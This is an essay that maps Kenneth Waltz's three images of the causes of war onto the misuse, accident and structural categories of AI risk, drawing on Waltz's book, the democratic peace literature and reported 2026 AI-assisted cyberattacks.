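# Waltz's three images of the causes of war and their counterparts in AI risk

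## Waltz's question and the three kinds of AI risk

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations for war by where they put the main cause. Some put it in human beings, some in the internal character of particular states, and some in the fact that states have no government over them. He called these three views "images". The book became a classic in the academic study of international relations, and it still sells well, according to Paul Viotti's intellectual biography, *Kenneth Waltz*.

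Writers on AI risk also often divide it into three kinds. People may deliberately do harm with AI (misuse), or AI systems may behave in ways nobody intended (accident). The incentives and surroundings in which people build and use AI may also lead to harm without anyone intending it or any system malfunctioning (structural risk). These kinds resemble Waltz's three images, though how closely is less clear. The answer has some practical importance, because people usually want to intervene where they think the main cause of a harm lies.

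### Three places to look for the causes of war

Waltz asked, "Where are the major causes of war to be found?" He orders the answers under three headings: "within man", "within the structure of the separate states" and "within the state system" (p. 12 of the Columbia edition). In the first image, wars come mainly from human nature or the conduct of individuals. In the second, they come mainly from the internal political or economic character of states. In the third, they recur because states live under anarchy.

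Anarchy, in the technical sense used here, means the absence of any authority above the actors that can protect them or enforce their agreements. It does not mean disorder. An anarchic world can stay peaceful for decades, but a state that is attacked has no higher authority to call on for help.

The three images give different explanations of the First World War. A first-image writer would point to the pride and bad judgment of the men who made the decisions in the summer of 1914, or to a general human readiness to fight. A second-image writer might point to Germany's internal politics. In *Interview with Ken Waltz* (1998), Waltz described Germany to Fred Halliday and Justin Rosenberg as a democracy unable to control its interest groups, including the navy, the steel industry and the landowning Junkers. A third-image writer would say that each power feared that a tolerable balance of power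 might later shift against it, and that none could count on anyone else for protection if it did. In his preface to the 2001 edition, Waltz names the war as his extended example of that fear.

All three accounts could be partly true at once. Waltz asked where the major causes of war lie, and calling one cause major presupposes that there are others. Paschalis Pechlivanis (2012), in *Anarchy and War*, takes this point from the theorist Hidemi Suganami. Waltz himself considered anarchy the permissive cause of war, meaning that under anarchy nothing stops other causes from leading to war. He still counted individuals and states among those other causes.

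### How Waltz came to the three images

Waltz arrived at the scheme while cramming for an examination. In the spring of 1951 he was a twenty-six-year-old graduate student at Columbia University, majoring in political theory. His second field was international relations, which he told Halliday and Rosenberg he had picked because it was the easiest one available to him. He had an understanding with his examiner, Nathaniel Peffer, that he could leave out international law and international organization. Then Peffer fell ill, and his replacement, William T. R. Fox, told Waltz that he had to cover the whole field. Waltz could not put the examination off until autumn because the army was about to recall him for the Korean War. He and his wife Helen gathered all the books they could find on power in international politics, and he tried to get through them in a few weeks.

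Waltz could make little sense of what he read about the causes of war, because writers who supposedly shared a subject reached contradictory conclusions and seemed to him to be talking past each other. In Columbia's Butler Library he realized that some of them located the major causes in individuals, others in states, and others in the international system. He wrote the three down on a piece of paper, and told Halliday and Rosenberg in a 1993 interview that he thought he still had it, faded and yellow.

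Waltz wrote a fifteen-page outline at an army post in Virginia. Fox did not much like it and suggested a shorter one. Many weeks later, in Korea, Waltz received a letter saying that the department's tenured members did not understand what he proposed to do, but that he could go ahead. He finished the dissertation in 1954, and Columbia University Press published the book in 1959.

So the scheme began as a way of sorting authors. The images classify theories of war rather than wars, and people can disagree about where a theory belongs. J. David Singer's *International Conflict: Three Levels of Analysis* (1960), a review of Waltz's book, contains an early example. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the time, traced the state of the world to forces in human nature, which seems to make him a first-image writer. Singer would have moved him to the third image, because Morgenthau's whole theory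 deals with states inside a system of states.

Singer's title also contains the phrase that Waltz had given up. Waltz first called his three answers "levels of analysis", but Helen Waltz persuaded him to say "image" instead. In the 2001 preface he calls her word both more elegant and more accurate. He thought that people who talk of levels easily slip into treating the choice among them as a matter of taste, or of what seems to suit the topic. An image is a picture in the mind. Nobody can see international politics directly, so anyone who wants to explain it has to form such a picture, filtering out a good deal to concentrate on what seems fundamental. On this understanding, someone who holds an image is making a claim about causes, and that claim can be wrong.

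Waltz also preferred "image" because he believed that a wide understanding of international politics requires an approach that begins with the system. He thought such an approach draws attention to third-image effects and makes sense of all three "levels" together. His choice of "image" therefore partly reflects his preference for the third image. The older phrase still survived, and Viotti uses it throughout his account of the book.

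### What Zwetsloot and Dafoe added to misuse and accident

The AI scheme, by contrast, added a third category to an existing pair. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a February 2019 Lawfare article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, described the division of AI risks into misuse and accident as the prevailing approach in the field.

They briefly define misuse as the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malice, such as faking video for political disruption or using drones as mobile improvised bombs. Accident risk covers harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and their typical case is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. People worried about misuse discussed how to keep powerful tools from unethical actors, for instance by reviewing research before publication. Those worried about accidents worked on making systems robust,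 so that they do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances, and interpretable, so that humans have some insight into what an algorithm is doing.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to keep the categories of misuse and accident, but they objected that both direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, which is often much longer. That step is the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in unintended ways. They too used 1914 as an example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to bring the war about because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. Historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered. If that interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though nobody misused them and they worked as their builders intended.

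Dafoe has made the same argument about the combustion engine, in a passage that *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) quotes. The harms he lists include urban sprawl, climate change, strategic bombers and blitzkrieg, and he finds it hard to blame any one individual or group for them. Blitzkrieg is a slightly odd example, since particular people chose to wage it. His argument fits the engine's overall effect on history better than it fits any single attack.

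The two authors proposed a structural perspective alongside the misuse and accident perspectives. Structural risk arises from the incentives and environment in which actors build and use AI, and from AI's effects on that environment. They took the word "structure" from social scientists, who contrast it with "agency". Misuse and accidents both trace back to an agent, a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better conduct would have made the harm much less likely. The structural perspective applies when changing one agent's conduct would leave the risk about the same.

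The word "perspective" was deliberate. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author later explained in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that one can look at any AI risk from a structural perspective, including accidents and misuse. The perspective therefore doesn't pick out a fixed list of risks, and it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They allowed that one could also define a category of risks in which structural causes matter most, provided one says so and accepts that its boundaries are vague.

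This makes the AI scheme more like Waltz's images than a plain list of hazards would be. But one can still use a lens for one problem and set it aside for the next, which is close to the casual attitude Waltz hoped to discourage when he dropped the word "level".

### The question of a debt to Waltz

Zwetsloot and Dafoe never mention Waltz or use the word "anarchy" in the article. They come closest to him when they write that countries that want to regulate a risky technology together "lack an overarching legitimate authority" that could help put a good scheme into effect. That is nearly a definition of anarchy, but the idea was already old by 1959, and a political scientist could have learned it from many sources.

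Both men probably knew *Man, the State, and War*. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale. Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, had done research on the liberal peace, the claim that liberal states do not fight one another, and Waltz questions a version of that claim in the book's longest chapter. Slides by Dafoe (2019), which set structural risks beside accidents and misuse, also include a comment that would be familiar to readers of Waltz, that competition makes many of AI's political challenges worse, especially security competition between great powers.

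But Dafoe gives another account of his interest in structure in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. He recalls starting a doctorate at Cornell in a department that studied the history and sociology of technology. He wanted to explain large, persistent patterns in technological change, but his teachers told him that this was technological determinism, the belief that technology drives history, and that no serious person held it. The writers he discusses are theorists of technology such as Langdon Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul. The railway and the combustion engine fit that background at least as well as they fit Waltz's ideas.

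The shared word "structure" is also poor evidence that one scheme came from the other. On page 12, Waltz uses it in the heading for the second image, where it refers to the inside of a state. He explains in the 2001 preface that he later redefined what he had called the state system as the structure of the international political system. A reader who matches "structural risk" to the third image because of the name is relying on Waltz's later vocabulary, or on the general vocabulary of social science. Without a documented line of descent, the match between the two schemes is a comparison, which is useful only if it explains something.

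### The proposed pairing

| Waltz's image | Where the main cause of war lies | AI counterpart | Where the main cause of harm lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human nature, or the conduct of individuals | Misuse | People who use AI deliberately for harmful or unethical ends |
| Second | The internal political or economic character of states | Organizational accident | How an organization is run, including its incentives, oversight and safety culture |
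| Third | Anarchy among states | Structural risk | The incentives and environment in which actors build and use AI, and AI's effects on that environment |

Misuse matches the first image because both trace harm to what people want and do. Structural risk matches the third because both explain how actors who mean no harm can end up in a disaster. The pairing in the middle row, between organizational accidents and the second image, needs more explanation.

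Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accident" to mean that a system failed to behave as intended, and they attribute the failure to an engineer who lacked patience, competence or caution. An organizational accident is a narrower category, in which the main causes lie in the organization that built or ran the system. Reading accidents this way moves the cause from the machine to the company or laboratory around it, which gives Waltz's states a counterpart with its own internal organization. This reading already goes beyond the 2019 article, which treats pressures inside a company as structural when it discusses a fatal Uber crash.

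Later three-part schemes also lack a counterpart to Waltz's second image. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but cautions that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what bears the primary responsibility: humans who misuse AI, misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend), or complex interactions among systems. Both schemes put the AI system itself in the middle category. Organizations may well be to blame for many malfunctions, but anyone who wants a second image for AI has to make that case.

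## Human nature as a cause of war, and the deliberate misuse of AI

According to Waltz, first-image writers usually blame war on selfishness, misdirected aggression or stupidity, and treat all other causes as secondary (p. 16). He quotes a crude version of this idea from Jonathan Swift, who thought the same impulse drives a bully to smash the windows of a prostitute who has jilted him and a great prince to raise armies (p. 4). If Swift was right, princes' stated reasons for war hide a motive they may not recognize, and economic explanations of war are irrelevant.

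### Pessimists and optimists

Some first-image writers, whom Waltz calls pessimists, think the defect in people is permanent. His main examples are St. Augustine, the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, and the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who wrote a great deal about international politics. Waltz also includes Morgenthau, the realist whom Singer wanted to move to the third image.

Augustine traced quarrels, robberies, murders and wars to people's love of "vain and hurtful things" (p. 25), and he attributed the weakness of human reason and will to original sin (p. 23). He did not expect a single world state to solve this problem, since the Roman Empire's size had produced wars he considered worse than those against foreigners (p. 25). He still wanted government, because he thought people would slaughter one another without it until nobody was left (p. 32).

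Spinoza reached a similar conclusion without appealing to sin. He began by imagining perfectly rational people. Each would care only about staying alive but would see that cooperation and the division of labor serve that purpose, so they would live in harmony without government (pp. 22–23). Real people follow their passions instead, and take more pride in the harm they do to others than in the good they do themselves (p. 24). He applied the same reasoning to states, which have to stay on guard against one another because passion may at any moment hide their true interests from them (p. 25).

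Niebuhr thought the root of evil was pride. In his view, people know they are limited and try to escape their limits by making themselves absolutely secure. He also thought that every new technique brings a potential for evil along with the good, because the instruments that protect people from cold and hunger also enable some of them to enslave or destroy others (p. 21). This is the closest Waltz's discussion of the first image comes to what people now call misuse.

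The optimists agree that the cause of war lies in people but believe it can be remedied. Their cures vary. Beverly Nichols, a pacifist of the 1930s, thought that war would vanish within a generation if the peace campaigner Norman Angell became educational dictator of the world. Bertrand Russell wanted a decline in the possessive instincts. The philosopher William James doubted that anyone could suppress the taste for fighting, and proposed diverting it by drafting young people to mine coal, build roads and wash dishes (pp. 17–18).

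The optimists in Waltz's third chapter are mostly behavioral scientists of the 1940s and 1950s, who relied on research where earlier reformers had relied on sermons and schools. James Miller, a professor of psychology and psychiatry, suggested planting a thousand social scientists in the Soviet Union, disguised as Russians, to find out what the Russians were thinking. The psychologist Gordon Allport wanted delegates to the United Nations to walk through a nursery-school playground on the way to their meetings (p. 46). Waltz objects that these optimists confuse knowing with doing (p. 59). Even if scientists could establish what sort of education makes people peaceful, somebody would still have to get the Soviet government to adopt it (pp. 55–56).

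Waltz also doubts that understanding reliably leads to goodwill. Alfred Milner, a British official newly arrived in Egypt, once said he hoped nations might come to understand one another better. His superior, Sir Evelyn Baring, replied that the better they understood one another, the more hatred there would be between them (pp. 49–50).

Waltz puts Augustine in the same class as people who hoped to end war through dishwashing because he classifies writers by where they find the cause of war, regardless of what they think can be done about it (pp. 12–13). Jonathan Dymond, an early nineteenth-century pacifist, wrote that any argument for a balance of power depends on our being wicked, and Waltz remarks that both optimists and pessimists would agree with him (p. 20). Optimists conclude that people should stop being wicked, while pessimists conclude that they won't and that governments should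 therefore look after the balance of power.

### The argument from 1910 and 1914

Waltz's main objection to the first image is that human nature may in some sense have caused the war of 1914, but if so, it also caused the peace of 1910. Between those years "many things changed, but human nature did not" (p. 28).

The argument rests on the idea that an explanation of war has to identify something that differed between the years of peace and the years of war (p. 29). People ask why there is war because war and peace alternate, and if either were permanent, nobody would ask about its cause. Human nature, on the pessimists' own account, does not differ from one year to the next. One can reply that human nature leads people to fight only some of the time, but explaining why they fight on some occasions and not on others still requires something besides human nature.

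Waltz compares the first-image writer to a runner who says he lost the race because he ran too slowly (p. 29). This explanation is correct but useless, and a coach would do better to ask about the runner's training, shoes and sleep, even though none of these changes his natural ability.

The objection leaves room for hope, because if human nature is only one cause of war among several, people can look for the conditions of peace without waiting for human nature to improve. If it were the only cause, and fixed, there would be no chance of peace (pp. 29–30).

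Evidence about how people behave does not settle whether they are good or bad either. One person can cite murders and thefts as evidence that people are bad, and another can cite acts of charity as evidence that they are good. A low crime rate might mean that good people are coping well with hard circumstances (pp. 27–28). Waltz takes a broader version of this objection from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that psychology is too general to explain why a society takes one form rather than another (p. 28).

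Niebuhr's reply, of sorts, was that the same structure of human character makes both Caesars and saints possible, and that this explains why every political arrangement turns out imperfect. Waltz accepts this as a useful warning (pp. 30–31), but points out that the only practical advice Niebuhr draws from human nature is not to expect too much. Niebuhr's other recommendations, such as preferring democracy to totalitarianism, come from studying causes that he himself calls secondary (p. 33).

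A permanent human readiness to fight cannot explain why a war starts when it does, but it may still be necessary to every war. Oxygen is necessary to a house fire, yet it cannot explain why the house burned down on one day rather than another, because it was present every day. Anarchy, the cause Waltz prefers, is no better at explaining timing. Europe was as anarchic in 1910 as in 1914, and Waltz himself calls anarchy only a permissive cause.

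Waltz also had a view of human nature himself. Clarkson (2025), in *The Rousseauian roots of neorealism*, traces his position to Rousseau's disagreement with Hobbes. Hobbes located the main causes of quarrel in human nature, and Rousseau objected that people are aggressive in some settings and not in others. Rousseau imagined people living so far apart that they hardly ever met. Then a flood or an earthquake pushed them closer together, and conflict began although their basic nature was the same. Waltz reasoned similarly about 1910 and 1914, holding human nature constant and looking for what else had changed. But Rousseau assumed that people were peaceable to begin with, and Clarkson thinks Waltz's later theory implies the same assumption, although most of its adherents say it sidesteps human nature. Brown (2009), in *Structural realism, classical realism and human nature*, likewise finds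 Waltz's rejection of human nature less clear-cut than it appears.

### Leaders who differ

The argument from 1910 and 1914 works only against explanations that rely on an unchanging trait. The first image also covers the conduct of particular individuals, who differ. Someone could accept everything Waltz says about human nature and still believe that Europe was unlucky in the men who held office in July 1914. Wilhelm II, Nicholas II and Franz Joseph reigned in both years, but other posts had changed hands. Leopold Berchtold, for instance, became Austria-Hungary's foreign minister in 1912.

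Waltz mainly discusses remedies for this possibility. William Borberg, a former Danish representative at the United Nations, wanted mental health experts to identify dangerous leaders and help prevent them from staying in power. The psychologist George Kisker wanted to keep such people from getting into power. Waltz agrees that screening might improve governments, but he cannot see who would persuade the world's governments to adopt it, or what a country should do if another country's screening failed to stop a new Hitler. He suggests that psychologists in the 1860s might have advised removing both Bismarck and Napoleon III for the sake of peace, and that acting on their advice would have caused more wars than it could have prevented (pp. 61–63).

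These are good objections to screening, but whether it matters for war and peace who the leader is remains a separate question. It is hard to answer from ordinary history because countries do not get their leaders at random. A country already heading for war may well choose a warlike leader, and a historian who sees the two together cannot easily tell which caused the other.

The economists Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, got around the problem by comparing cases in which an assassin killed a national leader with cases in which an assassin tried and failed. Countries where people try to kill the leader are often already in turmoil, so comparing them with quiet countries would be misleading. But once an attempt is under way, whether the leader dies depends a lot on luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about thirteen minutes before a bomb went off close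 to where he had been speaking. If luck decides the outcome, the countries whose leaders survived show roughly what would have happened in the other countries had their leaders survived too.

Jones and Olken collected 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. Their clearest result was that a country was more likely to move toward democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt on one. They also found that a leader's death tended to intensify small-scale conflicts already under way, and they found weaker signs that it shortened large wars. They concluded that small sources of randomness can have a pronounced effect on history.

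This supports the view that individual leaders matter. Human nature and international anarchy were the same in both groups of countries, yet fighting took a different course depending on whether the leader died. It is weaker evidence about what starts wars. The study measures the effect of losing a leader suddenly and violently, which brings reprisals and succession struggles as well as a new leader. It does not compare belligerent leaders with calm ones. Fifty-nine deaths are also a small sample for studying something as rare as the outbreak of a major war. The sample excludes the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, because he was heir to a throne and did not yet rule.

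### Motive, capability and access

People who worry about the misuse of AI also start from someone who wants to do harm. Besides a motive, this person needs a tool capable of doing the damage and access to that tool. In Swift's example, the bully who breaks windows and the prince who starts a war have the same motive, but the prince can do far more damage because he has an army.

AI mostly affects capability and access. A clerk may want to shut down his former employer's computers but be unable to write the software to do it. A model that can write and run the software gives him that capability if he can get access to the model, but his resentment is the same as before. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but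 highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they work.

Motive is not fully separate from the other two. Most motives are a matter of degree, and many people would do a bit of harm if it took ten minutes but not if it took ten months. When an attack becomes quick and easy, some of these people will attempt one. The number of attackers can therefore rise even if nobody's character gets worse.

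### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the UK's NCSC said in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI (summarized in Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model work through the steps of an attack largely by itself. Developers originally built these programs for red teaming, in which an organization has its own systems attacked to find the weak points. Their misuse is consistent with Niebuhr's view of human nature.

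Artex, the framework that was getting the most attention, was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission. The NCSC named five others and expected such tools to come and go. It said that, compared with human attackers working without them, the tools work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

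According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kind of weakness, and the AI agents used hacking tools that a typical attacker could already get. Capability grew because an attacker could do many more of the same things in a day, and at less expense. Attackers can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

Japan's privacy regulator also received a surge of reports, with 830 notices of breaches by unauthorized access in the first sixteen days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate was at least seven times as high. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is unconfirmed, and the number of reports can jump for other reasons. For instance, dozens of companies may have to report a breach at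 a single supplier. Even so, the increase is very large, and it came at the same time as the one in Britain.

Motive, capability and access leave out the victim, who gets a good deal of the NCSC's attention. At the start of November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents. He blamed vulnerabilities that organizations had "tolerated for far too long" and that attackers could now find and exploit at great scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. If so, much of the harm depends on how well potential victims protect themselves, and organizations can reduce it without knowing who their attackers are or what they want.

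### Controlling access

AI developers can do little about users' motives, and making a model less capable also makes it less useful to honest customers, so their remaining option is to restrict access to its capabilities. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic cannot know an applicant's motives, so it goes by the type of organization, on the assumption that a security firm is less likely than an anonymous user to want to misuse the model.

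Controls like these act on a permissive cause, much as a bank vault stops robberies without making anyone less greedy. They work only while attackers have no alternative. The NCSC found that attackers were running their frameworks on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it afterwards or check who is using it. Developers can try to stop resellers from selling access to their closed models, but they have no comparable way to control open-weight models that others have released.

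Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models in hacking ability by six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) by the research group Epoch AI. If the gap stays the same, the hacking ability that a company restricts in November will be available for anyone to download in May or June. Access controls alone only delay when a malicious person can get the capability, though the delay is useful if organizations use it to repair their systems.

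### How well misuse fits the first image

The first image fits a single attack well. A criminal who uses an AI model to break into a company's network is the main cause of the break-in, in the sense that first-image writers mean. The first image is less useful for explaining why attacks became more frequent. Human nature in Japan was the same in October 2026 as in the spring, so by Waltz's reasoning it cannot explain the sevenfold increase. The NCSC attributes the rise in Britain to tools that are cheaper and easier to access. People who work on misuse have in effect already taken Waltz's advice by accepting that some people are malicious and concentrating on what they can change.

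The two views also differ about how many people are at fault. Augustine and Niebuhr were writing about everyone, and Niebuhr complained that optimists overlook the potential for evil in all human acts (p. 21). Most discussions of AI misuse concern a few bad actors among many harmless users. Vetting applicants for access to a powerful model makes sense only if some people are more trustworthy than others.

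E. F. M. Durbin, one of the writers Waltz discusses in his third chapter, comes closer to the misuse view. He thought war came from human aggressiveness and that a new kind of emotional education might reduce it, but only over generations. In the meantime he wanted to restrain an aggressive minority by force (pp. 70–71). Waltz answers that if one political structure brings peace and another brings war, one can just as well call the structure the cause (pp. 71–72). Similarly, if a roughly constant number of malicious people do far more damage once capable AI models are free to download, it is reasonable to count those models among the causes.

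Waltz's doubts about screening leaders also apply to AI. He asked what a country could do about a tyrant who had slipped through another country's screening. A company that vets its users carefully faces the same problem when a rival, perhaps in another country, releases a similar model to everyone.

In one respect, the first image explains the misuse of AI better than it explains war. A leader who wants a war needs soldiers, taxes and many people willing to obey, all of which the other two images help explain. Someone with an agentic framework and a stolen account needs hardly anyone else. A person's intentions explain more of the damage when fewer people and institutions are needed to carry them out. AI may therefore be increasing the number of harms that the first image can nearly explain on its own, at least while the goals that matter are those of the people using AI rather than those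 of the AI systems themselves.

Misuse by governments needs a different explanation. Martin notes that, according to the FBI, state-sponsored groups as well as criminals were using Artex. An official who breaks into a foreign ministry's network may bear the ministry no ill will. It is his job, and someone else would do it if he resigned. Explaining his actions requires asking what his government wants and what its laws and institutions allow, which are second-image questions.

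## The internal character of states, and accidents in AI organizations

Second-image writers explain what a state does abroad by how it works at home. Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, advised rulers who feared civil war to find a foreign enemy for their subjects to unite against. Similarly, William Seward, Abraham Lincoln's secretary of state, suggested in April 1861 that Lincoln consider declaring war on Spain and France to hold the United States together. Waltz opens his fourth chapter with both men (pp. 81–82), then turns to people who concluded that if defects inside states cause wars, fixing those defects might end war.

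These reformers disagreed about how states should change. Kant wanted republics founded on principles of right, Marx wanted to change who owned the means of production, and Woodrow Wilson wanted national self-determination and democracy. They agreed that peace would come only when nearly all states had reformed (pp. 83–84).

### Peaceful peoples and warlike governments

Nineteenth-century liberals thought war was unprofitable, because a country could get a province's goods by trading with it, without the expense of conquering and holding it (p. 99). To explain why governments kept fighting, they usually argued that rulers gain from war even when the country loses, because war gives them an excuse to raise taxes, hire officials and tighten their control (p. 100). John Bright told his constituents in Birmingham in 1858 that England had fought with, for and against every considerable nation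 in Europe since 1688, and that perhaps only the "great territorial families" had gained (pp. 100–101).

On this view, the remedy is to let the people who would suffer in a war decide whether to fight it. Kant would have given the decision to the future foot soldier, and Louis Ludlow, an American congressman, wanted much the same in the 1930s. Jeremy Bentham relied more on public opinion. He proposed an international court that could not coerce anyone but would publish its opinions, leaving the public to shame governments into obeying (pp. 101–102). Kant also hoped that republics would obey international law voluntarily, because he feared that a world state strong enough to enforce it would become a despotism (pp. 163–164).

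Liberals who agreed on all this still disagreed about what a peaceful country should do while its neighbors remained unreformed. Richard Cobden, the English campaigner for free trade, opposed any government interference in another country's affairs, even moral suasion (p. 104). He expected trade and good example to reform other countries. Waltz thinks that geography and technology made such views plausible for the United States in the nineteenth century and, to a lesser extent, for England, which was so powerful that many people overlooked how much their safety depended on that power (p. 107). The Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini had no such protection, and asked whether it was enough to preach nonintervention while despots intervened wherever they liked (pp. 107–108).

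Wilson agreed with Mazzini. In April 1917 he asked Congress to declare war on Germany, and argued that only a partnership of democracies could keep the peace, because nobody could trust an autocracy to honor an agreement (p. 118). This argument can easily lead to fighting wars to make other countries democratic. Waltz found this frightening, partly because other people have missions too. Dostoevsky promised that Russia would make war on the West out of brotherly love, and Mao Zedong wanted a war to end war (pp. 111–112). If each side fights to save the other's people from their government, neither has an obvious point at which to stop.

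### The socialist parties in 1914

Marxists instead blamed capitalism. In their account, the capitalist state serves the owners of capital, war is an outward form of class struggle, and socialism will abolish war (p. 126). The English economist John Hobson, who was not a Marxist, described how capitalism might lead to war when industry produces more than it can sell at home, firms look for markets abroad, and their governments end up fighting over those markets. He calculated that empire cost a country more than it brought in, but argued that a minority of financiers and industrialists profited from it and steered policy (pp. 145–146).

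Lenin borrowed much from Hobson for *Imperialism*, which he wrote in 1916. He argued that the great powers had already divided the world among themselves, and that because their economies grew at different rates, they would keep fighting to divide it again. Unlike Hobson, who thought a well-run state could give up imperialism, Lenin thought capitalist states could not.

The Second International, the federation of Europe's socialist parties, resolved at Stuttgart in 1907 and again at Copenhagen in 1910 that if war threatened, workers and their members of parliament must do all they could to stop it (pp. 128–129). On August 4, 1914, the German Social Democrats, the largest of these parties, voted unanimously to fund the war. Most French and British socialists also backed their governments.

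The resolutions had allowed for defensive wars, and each party decided that its own country was defending itself. Waltz shows how hard it would have been for them to decide otherwise. French socialists feared that their German comrades could not restrain the German army, while German socialists feared that they themselves could, and that Russia would then conquer Germany (pp. 131–132). The more effective a party was at stopping its own country's army, the more it would endanger that country. A few weeks before the war, the French socialist Jules Guesde had warned that if socialists everywhere called a general strike, the country with the best-organized workers would be crushed (p. 132).

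Domestic politics also gave the German socialists a reason to support the war. Their party had won more than four million votes and almost a third of the seats in the Reichstag. If it opposed the war and Germany won, the other parties would take the credit, and if Germany lost, they would blame the socialists (pp. 134–135). The vote counts heavily against the idea that workers in different countries have a common interest strong enough to keep them from fighting one another, but given these pressures, it doesn't show that internal politics was irrelevant.

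Lenin at first thought the news of the vote was a lie by the capitalist press (p. 137). When he learned it was true, he blamed workers whom the capitalists had bought off with the profits of empire, and decided that party leaders would have to impose the unity that had not developed by itself (pp. 138–141). More moderate socialists blamed the Germans for failing to behave like socialists (p. 148). Waltz objects that if people redefine "socialist" whenever some socialists behave badly, one has to ask how excellent a state must be before the promised peace can begin (p. 156).

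### How good the states would have to be

Waltz accepts that bad states can cause wars. But he doubts that this means good states would bring peace (p. 122). Similarly, taking drunk drivers off the road would prevent many crashes, but sober drivers would still collide at a busy crossroads with no right-of-way rules.

Good states would still have disputes. Cobden told the House of Commons in 1849 that states should settle them by arbitration, as individuals do. Waltz replies that individuals accept a court's decision because somebody can force them to, and that few convicts would go to jail voluntarily (pp. 115–117). States have nobody to force them, so each would have to rely on the others' good behavior. This would be sensible only if every state were good and could be counted on to stay that way, a requirement Waltz describes in his 2001 preface as "the uniform and enduring perfection of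 all of them" (p. x).

The word "enduring" matters because a government may be confident that its neighbor is peaceful today and still wonder who will be in office there in ten years. If it arms as a precaution, the neighbor has a reason to arm too, even if neither has done anything wrong.

But perfection is a higher standard than the one Waltz set himself. On his first page he suggests asking whether we can have peace more often, rather than whether we can have peace where there has been war. A reform that made war rarer would meet this standard even if it did not guarantee peace. Counting wars is one way to try to find out whether democracy is such a reform.

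### Counting wars between democracies

Since the 1980s, political scientists have compared how often different pairs of states fight, usually by listing the pairs year by year and noting which consist of two democracies. Pairs of democracies fight far less often than other pairs. Jack Levy, one of these scholars, thought this finding came closer to an empirical law than anything else in the study of international relations.

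Something else might produce both democracy and peace. Rich countries, for instance, may be more likely to be democratic and also have more to lose from war. Nobody can test this by assigning governments to countries at random, so Kosuke Imai and James Lo, in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), asked how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the whole pattern.

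This kind of question became famous in the dispute over smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered in 1959 with a piece of algebra. Suppose that smoking is harmless and a hidden trait does all the damage. Let p1 be the share of smokers who have the trait and p0 the share of nonsmokers who have it. People with the trait get cancer with probability a, and people without it with a lower probability b. The risk for smokers divided by the risk for nonsmokers is then

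(a·p1 + b·(1 − p1)) / (a·p0 + b·(1 − p0)).

If the trait is more common among smokers, this ratio cannot be larger than p1/p0. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as nonsmokers, so Fisher's gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of a gene like that.

Imai and Lo carried out a sensitivity analysis on pairs of states, without assuming a particular statistical model of how wars begin. They found that a hidden cause could explain away the link between democracy and peace only if it were forty-seven times more prevalent among pairs of democracies than among other pairs. If 94 percent of democratic pairs had it, for example, no more than 2 percent of the others could. By their measure, the link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and scholars have not yet found a confounding factor nearly powerful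 enough to overturn it.

This is strong evidence against the objection that wealth, trade or some other condition explains the pattern. But the calculation relies on a list of which states were democracies and which of them fought, and it cannot correct mistakes in that list.

### Who counts as a democracy

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz attacked the list by pointing out that some American scholars had once thought imperial Germany a model of the modern democratic state. It had wide suffrage, honest elections, competing parties, a free press and a legislature that controlled the budget. After August 1914, the French, the British and the Americans decided that it was the wrong kind of democracy. Waltz was tempted to call the democratic peace irrefutable, because a democracy that goes to war with another is likely to stop regarding its opponent as a democracy. He had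 made the same complaint about the socialists forty years earlier.

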